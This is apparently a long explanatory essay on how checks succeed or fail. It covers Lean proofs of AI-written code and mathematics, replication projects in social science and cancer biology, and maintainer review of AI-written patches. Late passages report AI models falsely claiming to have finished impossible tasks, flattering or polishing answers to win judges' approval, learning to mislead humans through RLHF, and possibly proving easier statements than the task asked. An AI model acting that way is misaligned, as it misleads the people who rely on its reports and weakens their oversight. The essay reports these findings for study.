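| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

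On Verina, Claude proved 20% of its test-passing programs correct and GPT-5.1 proved 26%. On VeriBench, each model managed one proof.

The models proved none of the programs wrong, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of those without a verdict are probably correct, so these figures don't show that the tests let wrong programs through. They still regard the missing proofs as a problem, because a user has no verified reason to trust the code, but they expect better provers to leave fewer programs unproven. The experiment therefore measures how well two models could write proofs. If a benchmark had counted only the proven programs, most of the test-passing programs it rejected would probably have been correct.

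False fails matter less in training, where a model can try again, but it still has to find some proofs. With one proof in 153 tasks, these models would have had very little to learn from on VeriBench.

Amrollahi and colleagues also formalised six bugs from the open-source projects behind SWE-bench, including the one in SymPy. In every case, the faulty code passed the project's tests but violated the formal statement. The Lean code was short, with a median of 28 lines per bug. However, they picked the six from about twenty attempts and based each statement on an existing bug report. Given the same report, a programmer could have caught the SymPy bug with a single test on an unsorted list, although the formal statement covers every list. Extending the method to programs that span many files, store data or do several things at once remains unsolved.

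### When the proof and the paper differ

Mathematicians usually want to know whether the argument in a paper is right as well as whether its theorem is true. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a Lean proof may establish only that the theorem is true. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression is 1, but this product is −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted that proof, but this did not mean the original argument was right.

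They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, which consists of a long paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The corresponding theorem in Lean uses five, so it proves less than the paper claims. For a second estimate, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method.

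Differences between the Lean proof and the paper are to be expected, because the model revises the Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't compare it with the paper. If an argument in the paper is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it. This is harmless if the aim is to establish the theorem, but if the aim is to check the paper, the flawed argument will wrongly pass.

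Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

Translating the Lean proof back into English would not settle whether the paper is right, because someone would then have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, because whether a definition makes sense can depend on something no program can compute. That result concerns the worst cases, and a writer can often reword an unclear sentence. Some mismatches may be fairly easy to find. Astra found the missing derivative in less than four minutes, although the researchers had told it which lemma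 to examine.

The kernel also can't check whether people can learn anything from a proof. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but found its 166 pages very hard to learn from.

### The 722 manuscripts

All ten results that OpenAI released in August had Lean proofs. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, many of which had no Lean proof. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's count, in which about 42% of the main results have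 a Lean proof.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error in the withdrawn papers. The kernel would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign. But a Lean proof of a paper's main theorem doesn't guarantee that the paper is free of such errors, because the paper may prove the theorem differently.

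Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. The model's many failed attempts add to this worry, since even a careful reviewer may let some wrong proofs through. Lean's kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof, so almost every proof it accepts establishes its formal statement, however many problems the model tried. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate its success rate.

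Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Lean can relieve experts of checking every step, but they still have to judge which manuscripts are relevant.

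### Who writes the statement?

Proof assistants support the claim that a strong check leaves little room for gaming, as long as the solver doesn't control the formal statement. If people fix the statement in advance and allow only the standard axioms, a solver can cheat only by exploiting a bug in the kernel or the tools around it. The check takes little enough compute to run on every attempt, and repeated attempts don't make it easier to fool, as they can with a weak set of tests.

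This protection largely disappears if the same model writes both the statement and the proof, because the model can then prove something easier than the task required. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions behind the 722 manuscripts, because those questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. A Lean proof would show that the answer to such a question is correct, but not whether anyone had wanted the answer.

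Amrollahi and colleagues want experts to review every specification once, when a benchmark is built, so that the review covers all the models later evaluated on it. The reviewers have to read both the statement and the definitions it uses, and look for cases such as the empty list. This is still easier than reviewing a set of tests, which shows the intended rule only through examples. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a formal statement captures the library's intent, but Lean's rules determine the statement's literal meaning.

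For sorting, an expert can read the whole statement in a minute. Other tasks are much harder to state formally. To prove that an agent had delivered the reusable table for Angular, someone would first have to define "reusable" precisely enough for a computer to check.

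## Checking whether an experiment replicates

Lean's kernel can check a finished proof from the proof alone, but a reader can't check an experiment from the paper alone, because the paper's claim is about people, animals or cells that the reader doesn't have. To check the claim that a short nap helps people remember a list of words, someone has to find new participants, let half of them nap and count how many words each group remembers.

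Some easier checks use only the original data. *Reproduction* means rerunning the original analysis on that data. If a paper reports that the nappers remembered five more words than the others, a second researcher follows the same steps on the same spreadsheet and sees whether she also gets five. Testing *robustness* means analysing the original data in another reasonable way, for example by leaving out the people who lay down but never fell asleep. *Replication* means repeating the study with new data to see whether the finding holds. Many older papers use "reproduction" and "replication" interchangeably.

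A computer can do nearly all the work of a reproduction if the authors have shared their data and code, but often they haven't. The American defence research agency DARPA funded a programme called SCORE to find better ways of judging whether research is credible. SCORE sampled 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers that the teams considered for reproduction. They tried to reproduce 143.

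| What the team had to work with | Roughly the same result | Exactly the same result |
|---|---|---|
| The original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Public sources, such as a census, from which to rebuild the dataset | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |

Journals have since tightened their rules on sharing, but newer papers have similar problems. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (2026), Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio report on 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the original authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The final analysis usually ran without much trouble. The teams had more difficulty reconstructing the earlier steps, such as which participants the original authors had excluded and how they had built their variables.

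Even a perfect reproduction tests very little of what the experiment aims to find out. If the nappers in the first study happened to have good memories, reanalysing the same spreadsheet will give the same five-word advantage every time. Reproduction is still worth doing because it takes little effort and catches arithmetic mistakes and figures that don't come from the data.

Robustness checks go somewhat further, testing whether a result holds when other analysts choose how to analyse the same data. SCORE gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who decided for themselves how to answer the paper's question. Only 34% of their results were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.2. The analysts reached the same conclusion as the paper in 74% of the analyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24%, and found the opposite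 in 2%. These differences came from the analysts' choices, since they all had the same data.

Computers can also do parts of a replication, such as working out how many participants it needs, assigning them to groups and running the analysis. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes a project in which a second analyst redid the statistics of every replication. A single script can now regenerate all of those statistics. But people had to choose which claim to test, obtain the materials, decide whether the new study was a fair repeat of the old one, and collect the data.

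### A thousand hypotheses

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Each hypothesis predicts a direction, such as "naps help", and counts as confirmed only if the result is significant in that direction. The studies detect 80% of the true effects, a rate called *power*, and wrongly confirm 5% of the false hypotheses. This gives 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 64% of the positive findings are true.

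Now other researchers try to replicate all 125 findings in larger studies with 90% power and the same 5% error rate. About 72 of the true findings and two of the false ones pass. Of the findings that have passed twice, 97% are true.

These figures assume that everyone analyses the data in one way, chosen beforehand. If the original researchers try several analyses and report the one that supports their hypothesis, they may confirm 30% of the false hypotheses instead of 5%. The replicators may do the same.

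| False-positive rate | Positive findings | Share that are true | Share that replicate | Share of replicated findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in both studies | 125 | 64% | 59% | 97% |
| 30% in the original, 5% in the replication | 350 | 23% | 24% | 84% |
| 30% in both studies | 350 | 23% | 44% | 47% |

Even in a bad literature, 84% of the findings that pass a strict replication are true. When the replicators are as flexible as the original researchers, the share of findings that replicate rises from 24% to 44%, but fewer than half of the replicated findings are true. A field judged by its replication rate would therefore look more reliable if its replicators were careless.

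True findings can also fail to replicate. In the first row, about 51 findings fail, and eight of them are true. The share of true hypotheses is an assumption, and nobody knows the real share in any field.

### What the large projects found

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals, all published in 2008. Its 270 contributors worked for about three years. They asked the original authors for materials, had those authors and others review their plans, and registered each plan publicly before collecting data. On average, the replications had a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one reported. If the reported effects had all been real and accurate, about 89 of the 97 positive results should have been significant again, but only 35 were.

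*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), by Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, describes replications of 21 experiments that the two journals published between 2010 and 2015. The replications used samples that were on average about five times as large as the originals. Thirteen of the 21 experiments (62%) replicated, and the effects averaged half their original size, according to a summary by Calibration Ledger.

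A third project repeated laboratory experiments from influential papers in cancer biology. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compares 158 effects from 50 experiments with the original results. The newest and broadest project is part of SCORE, a programme that ran from 2019 to 2026 and involved 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tests 274 claims from 164 papers in fields ranging from economics to education.

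Researchers have no agreed definition of a successful replication, so each project used several. The table gives the success rates for the 2015 psychology studies, for the positive effects in cancer biology that were reported as numbers, and for the SCORE papers.

| What counts as success | Psychology | Cancer biology | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new result is significant in the same direction | 36% | 43% | 49% |
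| The original effect lies within the new study's 95% confidence interval | 47% | 18% | 29% |
| The new effect lies within the original study's 95% confidence interval | – | 43% | 39% |
| Old and new data together give a significant result | 68% | 62% | 75% |
| The researchers judge that it replicated | 39% | – | 51% |

The fourth criterion is lenient because it counts the original data as part of the evidence for the original finding. If journals publish mainly studies in which chance exaggerated the effect, that exaggeration carries over into the combined result.

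Effects shrank in every project. The average correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.20 in psychology, and the median fell from 0.25 to 0.10 in SCORE. In cancer biology, the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. Some shrinkage would happen even if nobody had done anything wrong, because journals select significant results (the regressional variant of Goodhart's law). Camerer and colleagues estimate that even the true effects in their sample were 71% as large as the original papers reported, and they attribute the disappointing results to both false positives and exaggerated estimates of true effects.

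The cancer project also repeated some experiments that had originally shown no effect. Of these null results, 12 of 15 replicated on most of five criteria, compared with 39 of 97 positive results. One would expect this difference if selection had favoured lucky positive results, though 15 is a small sample.

The share of findings that are true can differ from the 49% that replicated. If SCORE's replications had detected 90% of the true findings and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false ones, about 52% of the findings would have to be true to produce that rate. The real share may well be higher, because Tyner and colleagues planned most of their studies to detect effects of the reported size, and even a study almost certain to detect an effect of that size can easily miss one half as large.

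### Experiments that nobody could repeat

The cancer researchers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, but between 2013 and 2020 they finished 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why they didn't finish the rest. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it without asking questions. For example, one paper on prostate tumours in mice gave no protocol for growing the tumours and didn't define the "positive area" measured under the microscope.

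So the team wrote to the authors. For 41% of the experiments the authors were very or extremely helpful, and for 32% they were no help or never replied. The data needed to calculate the effect size were public for only four experiments, and for 68% the team couldn't get them even by asking. Once laboratory work began, 67% of the protocols needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, laboratory work began on experiments from four papers but produced no results.

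Psychologists had an easier time, but they also tended to choose experiments that were easy to repeat. In the 2015 project, no team took on 47 of the 158 eligible articles. Only six of those 47 were considered infeasible. The others often needed macaques, people with autism, brain scanners or expertise that no available team had. SCORE began work on 198 of its 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, and Tyner and colleagues say feasibility was the main factor in which papers these were.

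The success rates therefore describe only studies somebody could afford to repeat. Expensive studies might replicate better because their authors took more care, or they might replicate worse because they used fewer participants. Tyner and colleagues say it's easy to think of reasons for either outcome.

Publishing a full protocol makes it possible for others to show that a result is wrong. Punishing failed replications without also requiring complete methods would therefore reward authors who leave out details such as the cell density and don't answer letters, because others couldn't repeat their experiments closely enough to test them.

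### Did it replicate?

Anyone replicating an experiment has to decide which of its features matter, whereas a Sudoku grid can be checked without judging what the puzzle's author had in mind. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, point out that replication sounds simple, but it is harder to say what it means to repeat a method and what counts as the same result.

Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama. A researcher who repeats it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of whatever country the participants live in. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama in particular or about sitting presidents. The original paper may not make this clear, since its authors had no reason to separate the two in 2009. Tyner and colleagues describe the choice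 as a theoretical commitment, which can turn out to be wrong. SCORE handled such questions by having independent experts and, where possible, an author of the original study review each team's plan in advance. The reviewers could approve changes to the method that made the new study a better test of the claim.

Someone also has to choose which claim to test. A paper usually reports several results, and the title may rest on one that is hard to test. Camerer and colleagues picked the result they considered most important. The Open Science Collaboration took the last experiment in each article by default, but usually agreed to test a different result if the original authors preferred one.

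The criterion for replication comes next. Suppose the original nap study found that naps add five words, with a 95% confidence interval from one to nine, and consider two possible replications.

| | Large replication | Small replication |
|---|---|---|
| Words gained | 2 | 2 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.5 to 3.5 | −3 to 7 |
| Significant in the same direction? | Yes | No |
| Original effect within the new interval? | No | Yes |

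Both replications found the same effect, but the two criteria give opposite verdicts on each. The large study shows that naps probably help, though by less than the first paper claimed. The small one is too imprecise to show much, and it passes the second criterion only because its interval is so wide. Anyone who can choose the criterion and the sample size can therefore get the verdict they want. For example, a replicator can run a small study, then test for significance if they want the finding to fail, or check whether the interval contains the original effect if they want it to succeed.

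Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for whether a finding had replicated, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. When the researchers had to judge for themselves, they almost always went by statistical significance. Their agreement doesn't make significance the right criterion, and Tyner and colleagues acknowledge that other judges might have used a different one.

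More data would help more than a better criterion. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested SCORE's criteria by simulation and found that none could reliably determine whether studies of typical size had replicated. One original study and one replication often don't contain enough information. Combining the two with a correction for bias in the original gave estimates much closer to the replication's effect, which suggests that a reader who has to choose between the two results should usually choose the replication's.

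### The finding or the replicator?

If a replication fails, the original finding may have been luck. But the replication may also have been unlucky, differed from the original in some way that nobody thought important, or been carried out badly. Defenders of the original finding will usually prefer one of the last three explanations.

The sociologist Harry Collins described how checking a replication can become circular. In the early 1970s the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and other physicists built detectors and found none. To know whether their detectors worked, they had to know whether there were waves as strong as Weber claimed, which was what they had built the detectors to find out. Collins called this the *experimenter's regress*. A programmer without a test oracle has much the same problem.

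Researchers can partly address this problem by testing the apparatus on something they already know. Physicists can feed a detector an artificial signal. A psychologist who repeats the nap study can also test for an undisputed effect, such as people recalling a larger share of a short list than of a long one. If her participants show that effect but no benefit from naps, it is harder to argue that they weren't paying attention. A defender of the original study could still reply that the nap effect is more delicate.

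In the psychology project, the Open Science Collaboration found little sign that experienced teams succeeded more often, as they should have if incompetence explained most of the failures. The strength of the original evidence predicted success much better. Of the original results with a *p*-value below 0.001, 63% replicated, but only two of the 11 with a *p*-value above 0.04 did. (A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no effect, so smaller values are stronger evidence.) The replicators' skill may still explain a particular failure.

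A result can replicate even when its explanation is wrong. Suppose every nap study lets the nappers rest in a quiet room while the others fill in forms. If the forms are tiring, the apparent benefit of napping will replicate every time, even if sleep does nothing. Repeating the study faithfully can't expose this false pass, because a faithful repeat includes the forms. A new experiment in which the second group rests without sleeping would expose it, but people might disagree about whether that was a replication.

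The Open Science Collaboration tried to replicate 100 effects and concluded that it had not confirmed any of them as true or false. Its replications did change how likely the findings were to be true, sometimes by a lot. Getting much closer to certainty takes several studies by people with different ideas about what might have gone wrong.

### How to confirm a false hypothesis

A researcher's next job may depend on a significant result. If naps do nothing, a single test in the predicted direction will confirm the hypothesis one time in twenty. A researcher who wants better odds can count the words after an hour and again after a day, or exclude people who slept badly the night before, and each analysis is another attempt at the check. With seven independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%, which is the higher rate in the thousand-hypothesis example. Analyses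 of the same data overlap, so reaching 30% takes more than seven in practice, but most studies allow far more than that.

This practice is called *p-hacking*. In *False-positive psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated a researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after looking at the results, adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions. Using all four options raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. They also applied such methods to a real experiment and found that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger.

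No step in this is fraudulent. SCORE's independent analysts made different choices when analysing the same data, and they could presumably defend all of them. A researcher who tries four such choices may sincerely come to believe that the one that worked was the sensible one.

Selective reporting has a similar effect without any flexible analysis. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimate that 89.6% of the 3,066 reported results were significant. In the 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had positive results. With 80% power, only 80% of studies would have positive results even if every tested hypothesis were true, and only 12.5% do in the thousand-hypothesis example. Many negative results were presumably never published. If forty laboratories test a nap that has no effect and only those with significant results publish, readers will on average see two papers that agree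 with each other, and may mistake the second for a replication.

Careless methods can also spread when no one is trying to cheat. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) modelled this with laboratories that put different amounts of effort into each study. Those that took less care finished more studies and had more false positives, so they published more. The most productive laboratories trained the most successors, who copied their methods. Over the generations, effort fell and false findings increased. Adding replication to the model slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

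A laboratory rewarded for findings that replicate can raise its replication rate by testing things that everyone already believes. If 900 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true instead of 100, the same honest studies give 725 positive findings, of which more than 99% are true and 89% replicate. The rate rises without any improvement in the laboratory's methods, because it has replaced questions with uncertain answers, such as whether naps help, with obvious ones, such as whether people remember short lists better than long ones.

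The people who run replication projects don't want a replication rate of 100%. The Open Science Collaboration remarks that if first ideas were always right, there would hardly be a reason to do research. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects which treatments to try on patients. The replication project shows that many of the findings selected this way don't hold up, but it doesn't show how often early research rejects treatments that would have worked. A stricter check could raise the replication rate and also keep a useful drug from patients. How many false findings are worth tolerating depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so the number will be different for a laboratory exploring new ideas and a ministry about to change its policy.

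### Fixing the plan in advance

*Preregistration* is a direct remedy for p-hacking. Before collecting data, the researcher deposits a dated plan with the hypothesis, the number of participants and the analysis. If her plan for the nap study is to count words after a day and exclude nobody, readers can notice if she later reports the count after an hour as her main result.

They do have to look, and the plan has to be specific. "We will compare the memory of nappers and non-nappers" leaves open almost all the choices that Simmons and his colleagues exploited. Researchers may also have good reasons to depart from a plan, as the cancer biologists did when their protocols failed in the laboratory. Somebody then has to judge whether the change was necessary or merely convenient.

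In a *registered report*, the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. This removes the reward for a significant finding and some of the opportunity to produce one. The cancer project worked this way, and its reviewers were told to ignore whether a replication had succeeded. *An excess of positive results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports. The ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis in 96% of cases, and the registered reports in 44%. Such a large gap is hard to explain without selective reporting or p-hacking in the ordinary papers, though some of it may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. The comparison doesn't show how many of the results in either group are true.

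A more direct test would be whether findings from careful methods replicate more often. Protzko and colleagues seemed to have run this test in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023). Four laboratories looked for new effects, confirmed them in large preregistered studies and then repeated one another's work. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, with effects almost as large as the originals.

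In 2024 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper. The authors had stated that they preregistered their analyses, but they hadn't preregistered the one that supported the title. The editors also found that the authors had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The reviewers and editors had accepted the paper, which was about the benefits of preregistration, without establishing that its central claim was preregistered. Outside critics pointed this out.

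The case shows how the word "preregistered" can become a proxy. Readers trust it because preregistration used to take some effort and discipline, but if nobody opens the plan, researchers can write the word in a paper without that work. The retraction doesn't show that preregistration fails. Even without the error, the study would have been weak evidence that preregistration works, because it had no comparison group of laboratories using ordinary methods, and the four teams might have chosen effects that were easy to replicate.

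### Forecasts and automated checks

Replicating every finding is impractical, so researchers have also tried asking other scientists which findings will replicate. In a *prediction market*, people trade a share that pays one dollar if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means the traders collectively think the study has about a 70% chance of replicating. SCORE ran such a market, and a separate project had small groups discuss each claim before giving estimates. The Center for Open Science reports that, by their best measures, the market correctly predicted about 78% of the replication results and the groups about 76%. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Camerer and colleagues also found that other scientists' beliefs about which studies would replicate were closely related to which ones did, and concluded that the failures can't all have been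 bad luck.

A forecast is much weaker evidence than a good replication. Suppose forecasters correctly predict 77% of the findings that will replicate and 77% of those that won't. A favourable forecast multiplies the odds that a finding will replicate by 77/23, or about 3.3. In the thousand-hypothesis example, a successful strict replication multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 90/5, or 18. A successful replication by flexible researchers multiplies them by only 90/30, or 3, so a careless replication may be no better evidence than a forecast.

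Markets also need real replications, because the results determine which traders get paid. Their track record comes from papers whose authors weren't writing for the forecasters. If funders paid for favourable forecasts, authors would have a reason to learn what forecasters look for and supply it, such as a small *p*-value or an unsurprising claim. It is safer to use forecasts to choose which studies to replicate, because a mistaken forecast then wastes some effort but doesn't decide whether people believe a finding.

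Automatic forecasts would be cheaper still. SCORE paid three teams to build systems that predict replication from the paper and other information, including a market in which the traders were computer programs. None made consistently good predictions, although earlier studies had been more encouraging. Another SCORE analysis found that signs of credibility, such as whether a result is reproducible or robust, are only weakly related to one another, so there may be no general shortcut for assessing credibility.

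AI agents have done far better at reproduction. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark that Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and has to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the output. The best agent at the time completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% with a better set of tools. Its score under automatic grading had been 78%, and people had to check the failures by hand to find the correct answers that had been marked wrong.

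Those tasks come from papers that people had already reproduced, and the code and data were supplied. An agent can't rerun an analysis if the authors haven't shared their data, which was the case for most of the papers SCORE looked at. If the authors didn't record which participants they excluded, the agent can only guess. For papers with good records, though, journals could reasonably have an agent rerun every analysis before publication.

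Agents could also check robustness by running hundreds of reasonable analyses per paper, where SCORE could manage about five. But the same agents would be very good at p-hacking. A researcher could have one try a thousand analyses of the nap data in an afternoon and write up the one that worked. Unless she had registered a plan beforehand, a reader couldn't tell how many it had tried.

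## When people have to judge

The library's sorting program will need changes one day, perhaps when the library admits members who write their names in Greek or Arabic script. The programmer who makes those changes will want code she can follow. Someone has to read the code to judge whether it is clear. Tests of the program's output can't measure this, because a clear program and a tangled one can put the same names in the same order.

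People also have to judge when they can't fully write down what they want. A librarian may want a letter about late fees that is firm without being rude. She will recognise one when she reads it, but any rules she wrote would allow some rude letters and exclude some good ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy" and tasks with them, such as proving a theorem, "crisp". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could explain exactly how.

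The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which people are systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists usually correct such mistakes eventually, but some decisions can't wait that long. A company that wants to know whether a very powerful AI system is safe has to judge from indirect evidence, such as tests of the system's honesty, because releasing the system to find out could cause a disaster.

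### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Open-source software is a good place to measure what tests leave out, because maintainers read every proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large projects. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

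Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average for a whole task, so the agent's work could still save time.

METR's staff weren't maintainers of these projects, and the study had no human patches for comparison. METR corrected both weaknesses in a larger study, published in March 2026. Four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

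The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, or about 32. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of the problems would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, so the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR also converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from about 50 minutes under the tests to about 8 minutes under the maintainers, though METR considers these estimates less stable than its usual ones.

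The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- *Core functionality.* The patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs.
- *Damage elsewhere.* The patch broke other code in the project.
- *Code quality.* The patch was long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

Patches with either of the first two faults are false passes by any standard, and better tests could have caught many of them. Code quality is more a matter of judgement, and it explains some of the differences between models. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 wrote code of considerably lower quality than Anthropic's models did.

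METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after maintainers object, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers were reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models because missing tests had been the most common fault among the passing patches of 2025. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

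METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. In a small sample, this assumption was wrong for one problem in 27. The true error rate could be higher, given the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench's tests, and that would make the gap somewhat smaller. The evidence that the gap was growing is weak, and it largely disappears if you count only the models that were the best at the time.

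### How far do experts agree?

The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, although other people had already merged them into the same projects. Standards may have risen since then, and the maintainers lacked their usual tools. But they rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They seem to have agreed with the people who merged the patches that most were nearly right, but disagreed about whether that was good enough.

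METR's adjustment allows for good patches that the maintainers rejected, but not for bad ones they accepted. Let *g* be the share of patches that are good, *s* the share of good patches that the maintainers accept, and *f* the share of bad ones they accept. They then accept a share *a* = *gs* + (1 − *g*)*f* of all patches, so

*g* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose maintainers accept 68% of good patches and 34% of the patches being evaluated. If they never accept a bad patch, 50% of the evaluated patches are good, which is METR's figure. If they accept one bad patch in ten, only 41% are good. Nobody measured how often maintainers accept bad patches, and measuring it would require a better judge than the maintainers.

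The gap between tests and maintainers also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since only one pytest maintainer took part in the study, we can't tell whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or that person's.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, measured disagreement among its reviewers more directly in 2014 and 2021 by having two separate committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

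The two figures are consistent, although the second sounds much worse. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers, and they have 125 in common. Each then rejects the other 125 papers that the other committee accepted, half of its choices, so they disagree on 250 papers, a quarter of the total. If both had picked 250 papers at random, they would have had about 62 in common. The reviewers did considerably better than chance, but acceptance by one committee is still only modest evidence that a paper is good.

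Some of this disagreement isn't error, since one reviewer may value an original idea and another a careful experiment. But luck can still help someone who submits a lot of work. Kirgis and colleagues warn that the developer of an AI system can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

### Persuading the judge

Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces random errors but not the errors they share. A persuasive, flattering or polished wrong answer can mislead most of them. Flattery works best on a judge who has already expressed an opinion. An assistant that praises a manager's favourite plan may get a better rating than one that points out its flaw.

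Polish wins approval because people take clear prose, neat formatting and plenty of references as signs of care. That was reasonable when only a careful person could produce them, but a language model can add them to any answer, whether it's right or wrong. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, as with the programmers who wrote more comments without writing more reliable code. A confident claim to have finished can also mislead anyone who reads only the final message. According to an OpenAI figure cited by Bowkis and colleagues, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

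In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) was an early test of whether this training makes models more misleading. It compared a model before and after RLHF on questions about texts and on programming problems. A computer could check the answers to both, so the researchers knew when their human judges were wrong.

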